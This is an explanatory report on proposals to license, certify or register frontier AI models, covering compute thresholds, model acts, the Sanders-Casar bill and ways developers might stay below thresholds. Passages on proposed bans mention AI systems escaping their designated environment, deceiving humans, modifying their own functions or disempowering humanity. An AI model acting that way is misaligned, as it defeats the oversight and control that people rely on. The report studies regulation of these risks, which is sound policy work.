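# Licensing, certification and registration of frontier AI: permits, serial numbers and administrative procedure

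## What permits, certificates and registers are, and who has proposed them for AI

Licensing frontier AI means requiring a company to get official permission before it trains or releases one of the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the best-known ones. Governments already require permits for medicines, airliners, nuclear reactors and banks, and since 2023 some lawmakers, researchers and AI executives have wanted a similar system for AI. Others would accept weaker measures, such as a register of who is building what, or a certificate that a model meets a published standard. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a statute that requires a permit for a frontier model, though American officials have controlled some releases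 anyway.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

To build a frontier model, a developer needs thousands of specialized chips wired together in a data center. Many developers rent this capacity from Microsoft, Google or Amazon instead of owning it. The developer then trains the model on the chips. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes the untrained model as an empty structure of random numbers with no abilities. Training software runs huge quantities of text and computer code through that structure, has it predict the next fragment, and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. A run can take several months. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, and the largest runs take more than 10²⁵ of them. Because a developer can estimate this figure before the run starts, many bills rely on a compute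 threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the product. Deployment comes last, when the developer makes the model available to outsiders. The developer can offer the model as a service and keep the weights on its own machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

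A regulator can intervene at each step. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The steps overlap, however. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers use new models internally and try them on hired testers well before any public launch, so a model can have large effects while it is still officially in development.

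### Five kinds of rule and one developer

Suppose that an invented company, Larkspur, has trained a model called L-3 and wants to release it on March 1.

Under *registration*, Larkspur must tell an authority that the company exists, or that L-3 does. The authority can fine Larkspur for failing to register or for filing false details, and it knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. It cannot object to the launch, which goes ahead on March 1.

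*Certification* adds a judgment, though not necessarily one by the government. Larkspur, or an assessor it hires, signs a formal statement that L-3 or the company's working methods meet a stated standard. The authority may write the standard, decide who qualifies as an assessor and punish false statements. If L-3 fails, Larkspur cannot claim the certificate and may lose customers who ask for one, but it can still launch unless another law makes the certificate a condition of sale.

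A *license*, or permit, is official permission without which an activity is illegal. The authority that issues it can refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it. A license can cover either a company or an activity. If Larkspur held a company license, as a bank does, it might release L-3 and then L-4 without asking again.

*Approval regulation*, which is how drugs are regulated, closes that gap by tying permission to the product. Larkspur may not launch L-3 until it has submitted its evidence and a regulator has judged that evidence good enough, and L-4 will need a separate submission.

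In a *notice-and-block* regime, Larkspur notifies the authority, say on February 1, that it plans to launch, and the authority has until the end of the month to forbid the launch. If the authority does not forbid it, Larkspur may go ahead.

Approval and notice-and-block have very different results when the authority does nothing. Under approval regulation, Larkspur can't release L-3 until an official reviews the file, so an understaffed office hurts Larkspur by delaying the release. Under notice-and-block, Larkspur can release L-3 on March 1 without anyone in government having looked at it, and the public bears the risk.

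Laws do not use these terms consistently. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can end public trading in a company's stock by revoking its "registration", so that registration works as a license. An American who builds an experimental aircraft needs an experimental "certification" before testing it, which is also a permit. It is therefore safer to classify an AI bill by what the authority may do when it objects to what it finds than by the term the bill uses.

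### From a 2012 classification to the bills of 2025

Stanford Law School's *AI Classification*, whose first version came out in 2012, sorts AI systems into four levels and states whether each needs a permit. Level A systems answer queries from internal data and need no permit. Level B systems also draw on external data, such as the internet, and a permit is optional. Level C adds operation with minimal human intervention, and the permit is listed as "Optional/Mandatory". Level D, where a permit is mandatory, covers systems that have robust long-term autonomy, replicate or improve themselves, or exceed human intelligence. An AI agent that browses the web and works for hours on its own fits Level C, so the classification leaves open whether it needs a permit.

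Licensing became a serious political proposal in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. On May 16 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute, also called for a licensing regime, with security guarantees before deployment and limits on freely sharing the most capable models. Polls suggested that the public was receptive. Anderljung and colleagues cite one from January 2022 in which 52 percent supported a regulator that would pre-approve certain AI systems, and a later survey in which 70 percent did, though such polls are weak evidence of how people would weigh the costs. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a legislative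 framework that included licenses for advanced models. President Biden's executive order the following month set up reporting requirements for the next generation of models and computing clusters, which fell well short of licensing.

Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest argument for licensing that year. The 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They define frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is important to their argument because dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed in testing. They also argue that a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use, and that models spread through theft, leaks or publication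 beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. If all this is right, a regulator who punishes violations after the fact may act only once the harm is done and the weights have spread widely.

The paper proposes three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what companies are building, and a way to make companies comply. Licensing is one option for the third, alongside a supervisor with the power to penalize. The paper describes a license to deploy as the more familiar kind, since it resembles the rule for medicines. It adds a license to develop as a possible complement, because thieves can steal a model before release and because some developers may never release their models, using them in-house to produce other things. A development license might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new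 training run.

The same authors wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might well be excessive for the systems of 2023. They warned that rules written early could be based on a poor understanding of the technology and prove hard to change. Licensing could also burden safety research, strengthen the companies already in the lead, and let the industry steer its regulator if officials know less than the firms they supervise. The uncertainty that makes the authors want a check before release also makes it hard to specify what a model must do to pass. Smith, who also favored licensing, conceded that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy".

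In 2024 and 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published model acts (complete draft bills for legislators to adopt) centered on a federal permit system. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal safety evaluation before using an advanced model in interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

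CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison covering the period through June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to what companies already did passed. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would not have created a permit, but it would have put duties on developers, computing providers and auditors and required a means of shutting models down. A year later Newsom signed S.B. 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York followed with its own law in December 2025.

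### Who wants what in 2026

The idea of permits came back in 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains why the company changed its mind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take, so binding rules risked missing them, and Anthropic backed disclosure. Now, he writes, "the risks are clearly here." In effect, he is claiming that the condition Anderljung and colleagues set in 2023 has been met. Opponents of permits mostly dispute that claim or doubt that a government would use the power well.

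Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test models before release. The main dispute among the leading companies is now over what should happen after a bad result.

The most restrictive proposal in Congress is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders argues that a system smarter than people could act outside their control. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

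Amodei wants government to be able to block or reverse a release because he sees frontier models as similar to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if built badly. His company's written plan, Anthropic (2026), offers legislators a range of options under which an agency could halt further releases after finding specified violations, perhaps only by going to court. Developers would not need approval before each release, whereas an airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the regulator approves it, so the plan is closer to notice-and-block than to approval regulation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models. It would require disclosure and judicial review because it fears that a president could use secret decisions to reward friends and punish enemies.

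Hassabis proposes an intermediate approach modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of market access.

OpenAI has moved away from its 2023 position. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but says the evaluators' role is "not to approve or block deployments." Developers would decide on deployment, publish the findings and answer for the outcome. OpenAI says it is worried about a single institutional gatekeeper. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identifies this approach as the sharp difference from Anthropic's plan. OpenAI has not given up on certification, since Altman has also proposed an international forum that would certify countries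 and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage.

Several lawmakers also prefer disclosure and audits, which let outsiders check a company's promises without an official deciding what it may sell. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a June 2026 House draft that would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and publish their risk findings before each release. Under that draft, auditors would need a license but models would not. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, also includes transparency, independent evaluation and reporting in its full title.

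Some would rather not regulate models at all. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers an AI catastrophe unlikely and would by default apply existing laws to the uses of AI, sector by sector, but grants that a few of the proposals look practical in principle. The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like a Food and Drug Administration for AI, mainly because, as Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, it does not want the country to lose its edge over China. According to Axios, critics of the companies' plans object that startups lack the lawyers and security staff that would get OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through a complicated certification process.

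### Whether any law requires a permit

As of December 2026, no US federal or state statute required a permit to train or release a frontier model. The three state laws in force or enacted, in California, New York and Illinois, rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois also requires review by a third party, but this review is not a permit. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and mitigate risks, and it covers more kinds of harm than the American laws, but it does not require them to get a license either.

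China comes closest to requiring a permit. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from companies whose public services could sway opinion. Although this is formally a filing, companies have waited for officials to accept it before launching, so for public chatbots it has worked much like a permit. The measures do not cover research and development that a company keeps from the public, and they do not require a permit for training. It is less certain whether the remaining countries require permits, since comparisons such as the one from CSIS concentrate on American and European rules.

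President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and OpenAI then held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls releases much as it would under a licensing system, although no law requires a license. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models in mid-October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

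## Which stages of production need a permit, and which developers must apply

A permit law has to name an activity that is illegal without permission. The main proposals for AI would require permits for one or more of four activities: gathering a large number of AI chips, training a model, holding or publishing its weights, and deploying it. Officials can test a model only once it is trained, and by then someone may have stolen it, but if they step in earlier they have only plans to examine. Each proposal also has to define which developers must apply, so that a student with one graphics card is exempt.

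### Four points where a permit can attach

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned proposal from about 2023, begins by requiring a license to bring together more than roughly 1,000 chips designed for AI. It starts with chips because they are physical objects, only a few companies own them in bulk, and a video gamer needs just one or two. Training data, by contrast, is mostly public and easy to copy. License holders would have to keep hackers out and report any job big enough to be a major training run, so officials would learn of runs that developers had not declared.

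Officials can't tell from a chip permit what a run produces, since the same machines could be used to forecast the weather. An American permit also doesn't cover data centers abroad. A developer could spread a run over several small sites connected by the internet, though according to the proposal this adds cost, and more so for more capable models.

A training permit applies before the model exists, so officials can insist on good security before there is anything to steal. They can require the developer to isolate the model from outside networks until someone has tested it. The permit also covers models that a company never releases. But officials cannot test the model before they grant the permit, so they have to judge a plan and a forecast, and the forecast may be wrong. A training permit also does little about fine-tuning, which is training an existing model a little further for a particular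 purpose. Fine-tuning takes so little computation that one person can do it with a handful of chips.

A permit for weights applies to anyone who has a copy, including a cloud company that hosts the model or a university that receives it for research. The permit would make it an offense to possess the weights without one, which would cover thieves, who will not apply. It would also oblige legitimate holders to guard their copies. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* would require a license for publishing only the first time a developer publishes a model's weights, because after that nobody can control the copies. People could alter the model and upload new versions anonymously, and a license for those versions would be practically unenforceable, according to the proposal.

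A deployment permit is the easiest kind to understand, and the one officials have the most evidence to judge. By then the model is finished, testers can try to make it misbehave, and the developer can describe who will use it and how. The September 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which would make a federal evaluation a condition of deployment, applies only at this stage.

A permit required only for deployment does not cover the period before it. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from the previous section, finishes training L-3 in November and applies in December to launch on March 1. For more than three months the weights sit on its servers, and its engineers use the model every day. If someone steals a copy of the weights in January, while officials are still reviewing the application, they can refuse the launch, but that won't stop the thief from distributing the model.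 In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model did leak, and outsiders were soon fine-tuning their own copies.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* argues for permits at several stages because uploading a file anonymously is so easy that officials can't police publication unless they already know who is training powerful models, which requires knowing who has the chips. This is a good argument for some oversight at each stage, but a weaker one for a permit at each stage, since the government might learn about chips and training runs from a register and require a permit only at the stage where refusing one does the most good.

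### The Center for AI Policy's two model acts

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (April 2024) requires permits at all four points. Larkspur would need separate permits for its hardware, for training L-3, for L-3's weights and for deploying L-3. It would have to apply again for L-4 and for any substantial change to L-3. A fast track would make the process easier for systems whose intended use justifies it. A new federal agency would score applications against a set of criteria and revise those criteria at least once a year.

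The act sorts systems into four levels of concern. The lowest covers every system that the other three leave out. A system is of medium concern if its final training run used at least 10²⁴ FLOP and it does not qualify for a higher level. The high level has no compute threshold. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a detailed review of the act, quotes it as covering systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, and also those "at or very near the frontier of AI development", because nobody fully understands the threats they pose. Nobody would be allowed to create or deploy a system of extremely high concern, the top level, in the near future, but the drafters left the agency to define what counts as one.

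The reviewer was broadly sympathetic but thought 10²⁴ FLOP was too low. Leaving the top level undefined is a more serious problem, because the ban could cover nothing, or could cover products already on sale. A developer could also use the fast track to get an easier review by describing a general-purpose model as a tool for one harmless job, and then find that customers use it for other purposes. Another reader of the draft objected that the agency could tighten its definitions almost at will but would have to make formal findings before relaxing them, so the permit system would tend to grow.

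A year later, in April 2025, the organization announced the much narrower "Responsible AI Act of 2025" (Center for AI Policy, 2025). It exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited applications. The main permit is for deployment. Independent auditors would first have to confirm that the developer had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit. The announcement mentions no permit for chips, but it proposes minimum standards for data centers, covering physical security, cybersecurity and customer identity checks.

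The billion-dollar threshold would exempt nearly every startup, university and company that adapts other people's models. A developer below the threshold might train a dangerous model without ever being audited, so the act's protection against theft before release depends almost entirely on the data-center standards.

### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, wants an independent American regulator that has bipartisan commissioners and is funded by fees from the companies it supervises. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out three licenses.

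Data centers and cloud companies would need a *compute license* if they operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. A developer would need a *training license* for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit plans for managing risk, including a procedure for shutting the model down. A company building a product on a licensed model would need a third license, for applications, and would declare what the product is for and which sector will use it.

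This last license greatly increases the number of applicants. A software company that wants to turn L-3 into a tool for sorting emergency-room patients must apply, even though it has trained nothing. ControlAI's reason is that a developer might build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use, which is also the risk in the Center for AI Policy's fast track. To limit the paperwork, the regulator would automatically approve applications that are substantially similar to existing ones and involve no significant gain in capability, though someone would still have to decide what counts as similar and what counts as significant.

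ControlAI would also ban some capabilities outright, even in models below the computation limits. AI would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its designated environment, or, even with authorization, reach outside systems to a degree the regulator considered unsafe. AI systems also "should not improve or develop other AI systems". These bans would close the gap left by a compute threshold, but some are very broad. For example, a coding assistant that helps an engineer fix a training program is arguably an AI system improving another AI system.

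ControlAI's scheme has no separate license for weights, so protection against theft would have to come from the conditions on training and computing. ControlAI has since written an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill for the United Kingdom, which the Labour politician Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law.

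### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and subject "advanced AI" to a temporary pause and a permit system. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

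The pause has no end date, so its length would depend on how fast the government hired people and wrote rules. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or might shorten it by declaring the department ready with only minimal rules.

Accounts differ on which stages of production would need permission. Cappelletti mentions federal approval before deployment. Stan reports that a company would need a charter from the department before building or selling advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes credentials that a lab would need to work on advanced AI at all.

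The accounts are compatible if there are two permissions, a charter for the company before it builds anything and an approval for each system before its public release. Cappelletti's report would then have left out the charter. On this reading, the bill does require permission for training, because a company without a charter could not legally train an advanced model. It remains unclear whether the department must approve each development plan or only receive it. If it only receives the plan, a chartered company could start new training runs without further approval, and officials could not veto a system until deployment.

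Wilkins adds that the department's secretary would have complete access to a lab's digital and physical infrastructure and could change the threshold for advanced AI as the technology changed. If so, 10²⁵ is a starting figure, and what the bill covers in five years would depend on the secretary.

The line between advanced AI and superintelligence is harder to draw. Sanders and Casar's one-page outline defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In Stan's account of the bill itself, the bar is somewhat higher, and a system must outperform humans in most domains or tasks. Read literally, the outline's definition may already cover some models on sale in 2026, in which case the permanent ban would apply to much of what the permit system is meant to handle. The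 second half of the definition, a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, is much narrower but harder to test.

Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan calls self-modification a warning sign. The difference matters to applicants because a ban would make a model with such a capability illegal, whereas a warning sign might only lead to closer monitoring or to supervised removal of the capability, which the sponsors' outline also provides for.

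Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that usually opposes restrictions on technology, thinks the bill would prevent those breakthroughs. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in ITIF (2026). This objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban on superintelligence, since 10²⁵ operations is not a high figure by 2026 standards and many useful products would exceed it. Other critics accept the danger but object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill requires the department to seek such an agreement, but the pause does not depend on reaching one.

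Wilkins reported in November, after the congressional elections, that some members of the incoming Democratic majority wanted to make a pause one of their first acts. The bill, H.R. 10538 in the House, lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Moderate Democrats had not committed themselves, and President Trump opposes binding limits of this kind.

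### Drawing the line by computation

Most of these proposals use a compute threshold for at least one of their permits. Engineers estimate the computation for a standard language model in advance with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) used to train the model. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10²⁶, operations.

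How long it takes to perform 10²⁶ operations depends on the hardware. Suppose Larkspur rents 100,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Together they can perform at most 10²⁰ operations a second. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they manage 40 percent of this, or 4 × 10¹⁹. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company with 1,000 of the same chips would need a hundred times as long, nearly eight years.

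By the same figures, each chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. If we assume, for illustration, that a chip rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million.

| Line | Rules that use it | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2024 model act, medium concern | 7 hours | 29 days | $1.4 million |
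| 10²⁵ FLOP | ControlAI training license; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; EU AI Act | 3 days | 9½ months | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York laws | 29 days | 8 years | $139 million |
| About 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 model act, if the whole $1 billion goes on one run | 7 months | 57 years | $1 billion |

In the last row, the Center for AI Policy's first act puts a system at the medium level after a training run costing about $1.4 million at these prices. Its second act, a year later, exempts developers who spend up to $1 billion, about 700 times as much. The comparison is rough because the two thresholds trigger different duties. A $1 billion training budget also has to pay for data, failed experiments and perhaps salaries, so the largest single run it could support would be smaller than the table suggests.

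ControlAI's limit for data centers is low compared with its limit for training. A data center would reach 10¹⁷ operations a second with 100 of these chips, which would take almost eight years to train a model of 10²⁵ FLOP. This makes evasion difficult, because a developer who wanted to train such a model in 100 days without a licensed data center would have to divide the work among about 29 sites, each just under the limit. But the low limit would also require many universities and ordinary companies to get a license even though they have no intention of training a frontier model. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* sets its limit at 1,000 chips, which would exempt most of them.

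That proposal measures training in "bit operations" rather than FLOP, and sets its threshold at 10²⁷. On a common convention, one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, so the threshold is equivalent to 6.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Larkspur's data center would reach it in about 18 days. A reader who mistook 10²⁷ for a FLOP figure would think the threshold 16 times higher than it is, and would expect the data center to take more than nine months to reach it.

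The unit also affects developers' incentives. If Larkspur trains with 8-bit numbers, each operation counts for half as much, so it can perform 1.25 × 10²⁶ of them before it needs a license. This is somewhat reasonable, because an 8-bit operation is less precise and takes less work. But if engineers learn to train equally good models with 8-bit numbers, the developer's allowance doubles with no loss of model quality. A count in FLOP avoids this problem. A law that uses bit operations would also need to define them, because an engineer who counted every logical step inside a multiplication would get a far larger number than the convention gives.

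### Drawing it by money or by capability

Legislators often add a financial test to protect small companies. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the New York firm Cravath, compare several of these tests in *Beyond FLOPs*. In their account, California's S.B. 53 covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP but reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law applies only above both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing costs.

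Revenue is easy to check, but it measures how well a company sells things. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product has no revenue, yet it might be training a more capable model than a profitable competitor. Spending is a more relevant measure, but it falls as chips get cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, Larkspur's run of 10²⁶ operations costs $139 million and meets both of New York's conditions. At $1 it costs about $70 million, and the law no longer covers the same model because New York requires both conditions. Requiring only one would keep the model covered, but would also bring in more developers.

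A spending threshold also needs a defined period and group of companies. A developer that spends $400 million a year for three years could be above or below the 2025 model act's threshold, depending on whether the count restarts each year. Two subsidiaries could each spend $600 million and stay below the threshold, even though their combined spending exceeds it. Adding up the spending of affiliated companies deals with the subsidiary problem, and a multi-year total for each model and its predecessors would help with spending spread over several years.

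A capability threshold is the most direct rule when the concern is what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. It applies to any model with that ability, whatever the model cost to train. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, however, so the threshold works for a deployment permit but hardly for a training permit, unless developers can reliably predict the results of a run. Developers also have some reason not to look too hard for an ability that would put them in a stricter category.

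Relative definitions, such as the 2024 model act's "at or very near the frontier", avoid fixed numbers and move up automatically as the field advances. But a model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer meets the definition, even though it is as dangerous as before and many more people may now have it. The act would need its other criterion, on security risks, to cover that model.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer may argue that its model does not, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities. This is probably the most workable arrangement available, since developers mostly know whether their models are covered and the Commission can still correct bad cases. But it gives the Commission discretion, and Rosenthal-Larrea and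 Finn warn that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty for developers. Designation would matter more under a permit law than under the AI Act, which gives developers of designated models extra duties but does not require them to get permission.

### How a developer might stay below the line

A company could avoid a permit by dividing its training into sessions. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, Larkspur could train L-3 in three sessions of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a month apart, saving the weights after each. The model would receive 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, though each session would be well under the limit. Regulators can prevent this by adding the sessions together, as the EU does when it counts the cumulative computation used in training. The 2024 model act's phrase "final training run" offers less protection. The drafters presumably wanted to exclude experiments,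 but a lawyer could argue that only the third session counts.

Officials can add up the sessions only if they know that the sessions involve the same model. If Larkspur moved the weights to a different cloud company each time, each company would see only one modest job. To counter this kind of evasion, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* also proposes a review for any model that exceeds a simple threshold, such as a number of parameters. The review would take place before the model's weights could spread, however the developer had trained it. At the time, a few dozen models had more than 100 billion parameters.

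Much of the computation used to train a recent model comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Suppose the model L-3 receives 8 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover L-3 only if it counted both phases. California's S.B. 53 expressly counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer.

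Measures of training computation exclude the computation a model uses to answer questions. If a model gets better results by working on a problem for an hour instead of a minute, its owner can raise its performance after the permit decision by spending more on each answer. Testers could allow for this by evaluating the model with a generous limit on time and spending, but they would have to guess what future users could afford and revise the guess as prices fell.

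Distillation is a bigger loophole. A developer sends a powerful "teacher" model many questions and trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that the student can pick up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation, because most of the computation was done when someone else trained the teacher. A student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 1 percent of California's limit. They say that New York's law covers models distilled from a model that itself meets the law's conditions, and that a bill in Arizona has the same clause, but that California's law does not.

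New York's approach seems right in principle, but without some minimum size or capability, a clause on distillation would cover tiny models that learn only a teacher model's writing style. Such a clause is also hard to enforce against a developer who queries the teacher through an ordinary customer account without disclosing it. The company that runs the teacher is likely to notice the unusual traffic before any official does, so an effective rule might also require that company to report it.

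Fine-tuning is harder to regulate, because the person doing it may not be a company. Someone who downloads published weights can remove the safeguards or train the model in a dangerous specialty with very little computation. Adding this person's computation to the original developer's would put the altered model over the threshold, but it would also require every hobbyist who adjusts a large open model to apply for a license. A better solution is to test the original model more strictly before anyone publishes it, including by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it becomes. ControlAI would also use its application license to check modifications that increase a model's capabilities, which could work for businesses that sell products openly.

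More efficient training methods are the only problem here that can arise without bad intent. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn list several. In a *mixture of experts*, the model processes each piece of text with only a few of its many parts, so N in the formula above counts only the parameters in use. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses a tenth of them at a time, training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, though a model of the same size that uses all its parameters would usually be somewhat more capable.

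They also cite Griffin, a 2024 Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens, and the hierarchical reasoning model, a 2025 design that did well on difficult reasoning tasks with few parameters. Both were small research systems, and the second was not a general-purpose model. Researchers keep finding savings, but these results do not show that anyone can build a frontier model for a sixth of the usual price.

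Even moderate gains in training efficiency eventually make a fixed computation threshold outdated. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could then be matched in 2028 by one that took 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below the California and New York limits. The threshold would therefore miss some models as capable as those that first worried legislators. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold also covers some models that are by then well behind the frontier.

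The threshold for requiring a permit will need updating, and proposals differ on who should do it. California requires its Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027. ControlAI would give the job to a board of experts, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Wilkins, would give it to a cabinet secretary. A single official can act faster than a legislature, which would help if a new training method suddenly made dangerous models cheap to build. But that official could also lower the threshold to cover a disfavored company or raise it to exempt a favored one. Requiring published reasons for any change would reduce that risk while still allowing the threshold to change.

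Specialized models may need their own compute threshold, because a small model trained on genetic sequences can still be useful for designing a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a Treasury rule on investment in China, in force since January 2025, also sets a lower threshold for them. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 act, by contrast, exempts narrow AI with limited applications. Unless the exemption excludes biological models, it could cover a model that only designs viruses.

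## Registering developers and models

Registration is the lightest duty a legislature can impose on developers who meet a law's threshold for coverage. Governments already keep registers of companies, chemicals, pesticides and medical devices. AI registers differ in what triggers a filing and what officials do with it.

### A registration form, filled in

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a central database of frontier models. The authority running it could not refuse an entry, and developers would not have to meet any safety standard to register. McKernon and colleagues think that AI safety standards are still too immature to enforce, and that a register can collect the evidence for better ones.

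A developer would have to register a model that met any one of four tests. Three set a minimum size: 10²⁶ FLOP of training, 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, or 10¹² parameters active while the model runs. These figures are meant to leave out every model released before January 2024. The fourth has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP but applies only to models with a link to a dangerous field, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication.

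Suppose Larkspur's L-3 has one trillion parameters, all of them active. Larkspur trained it on 13 trillion tokens and then with reinforcement learning, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. L-3 therefore meets the tests for computation and parameters.

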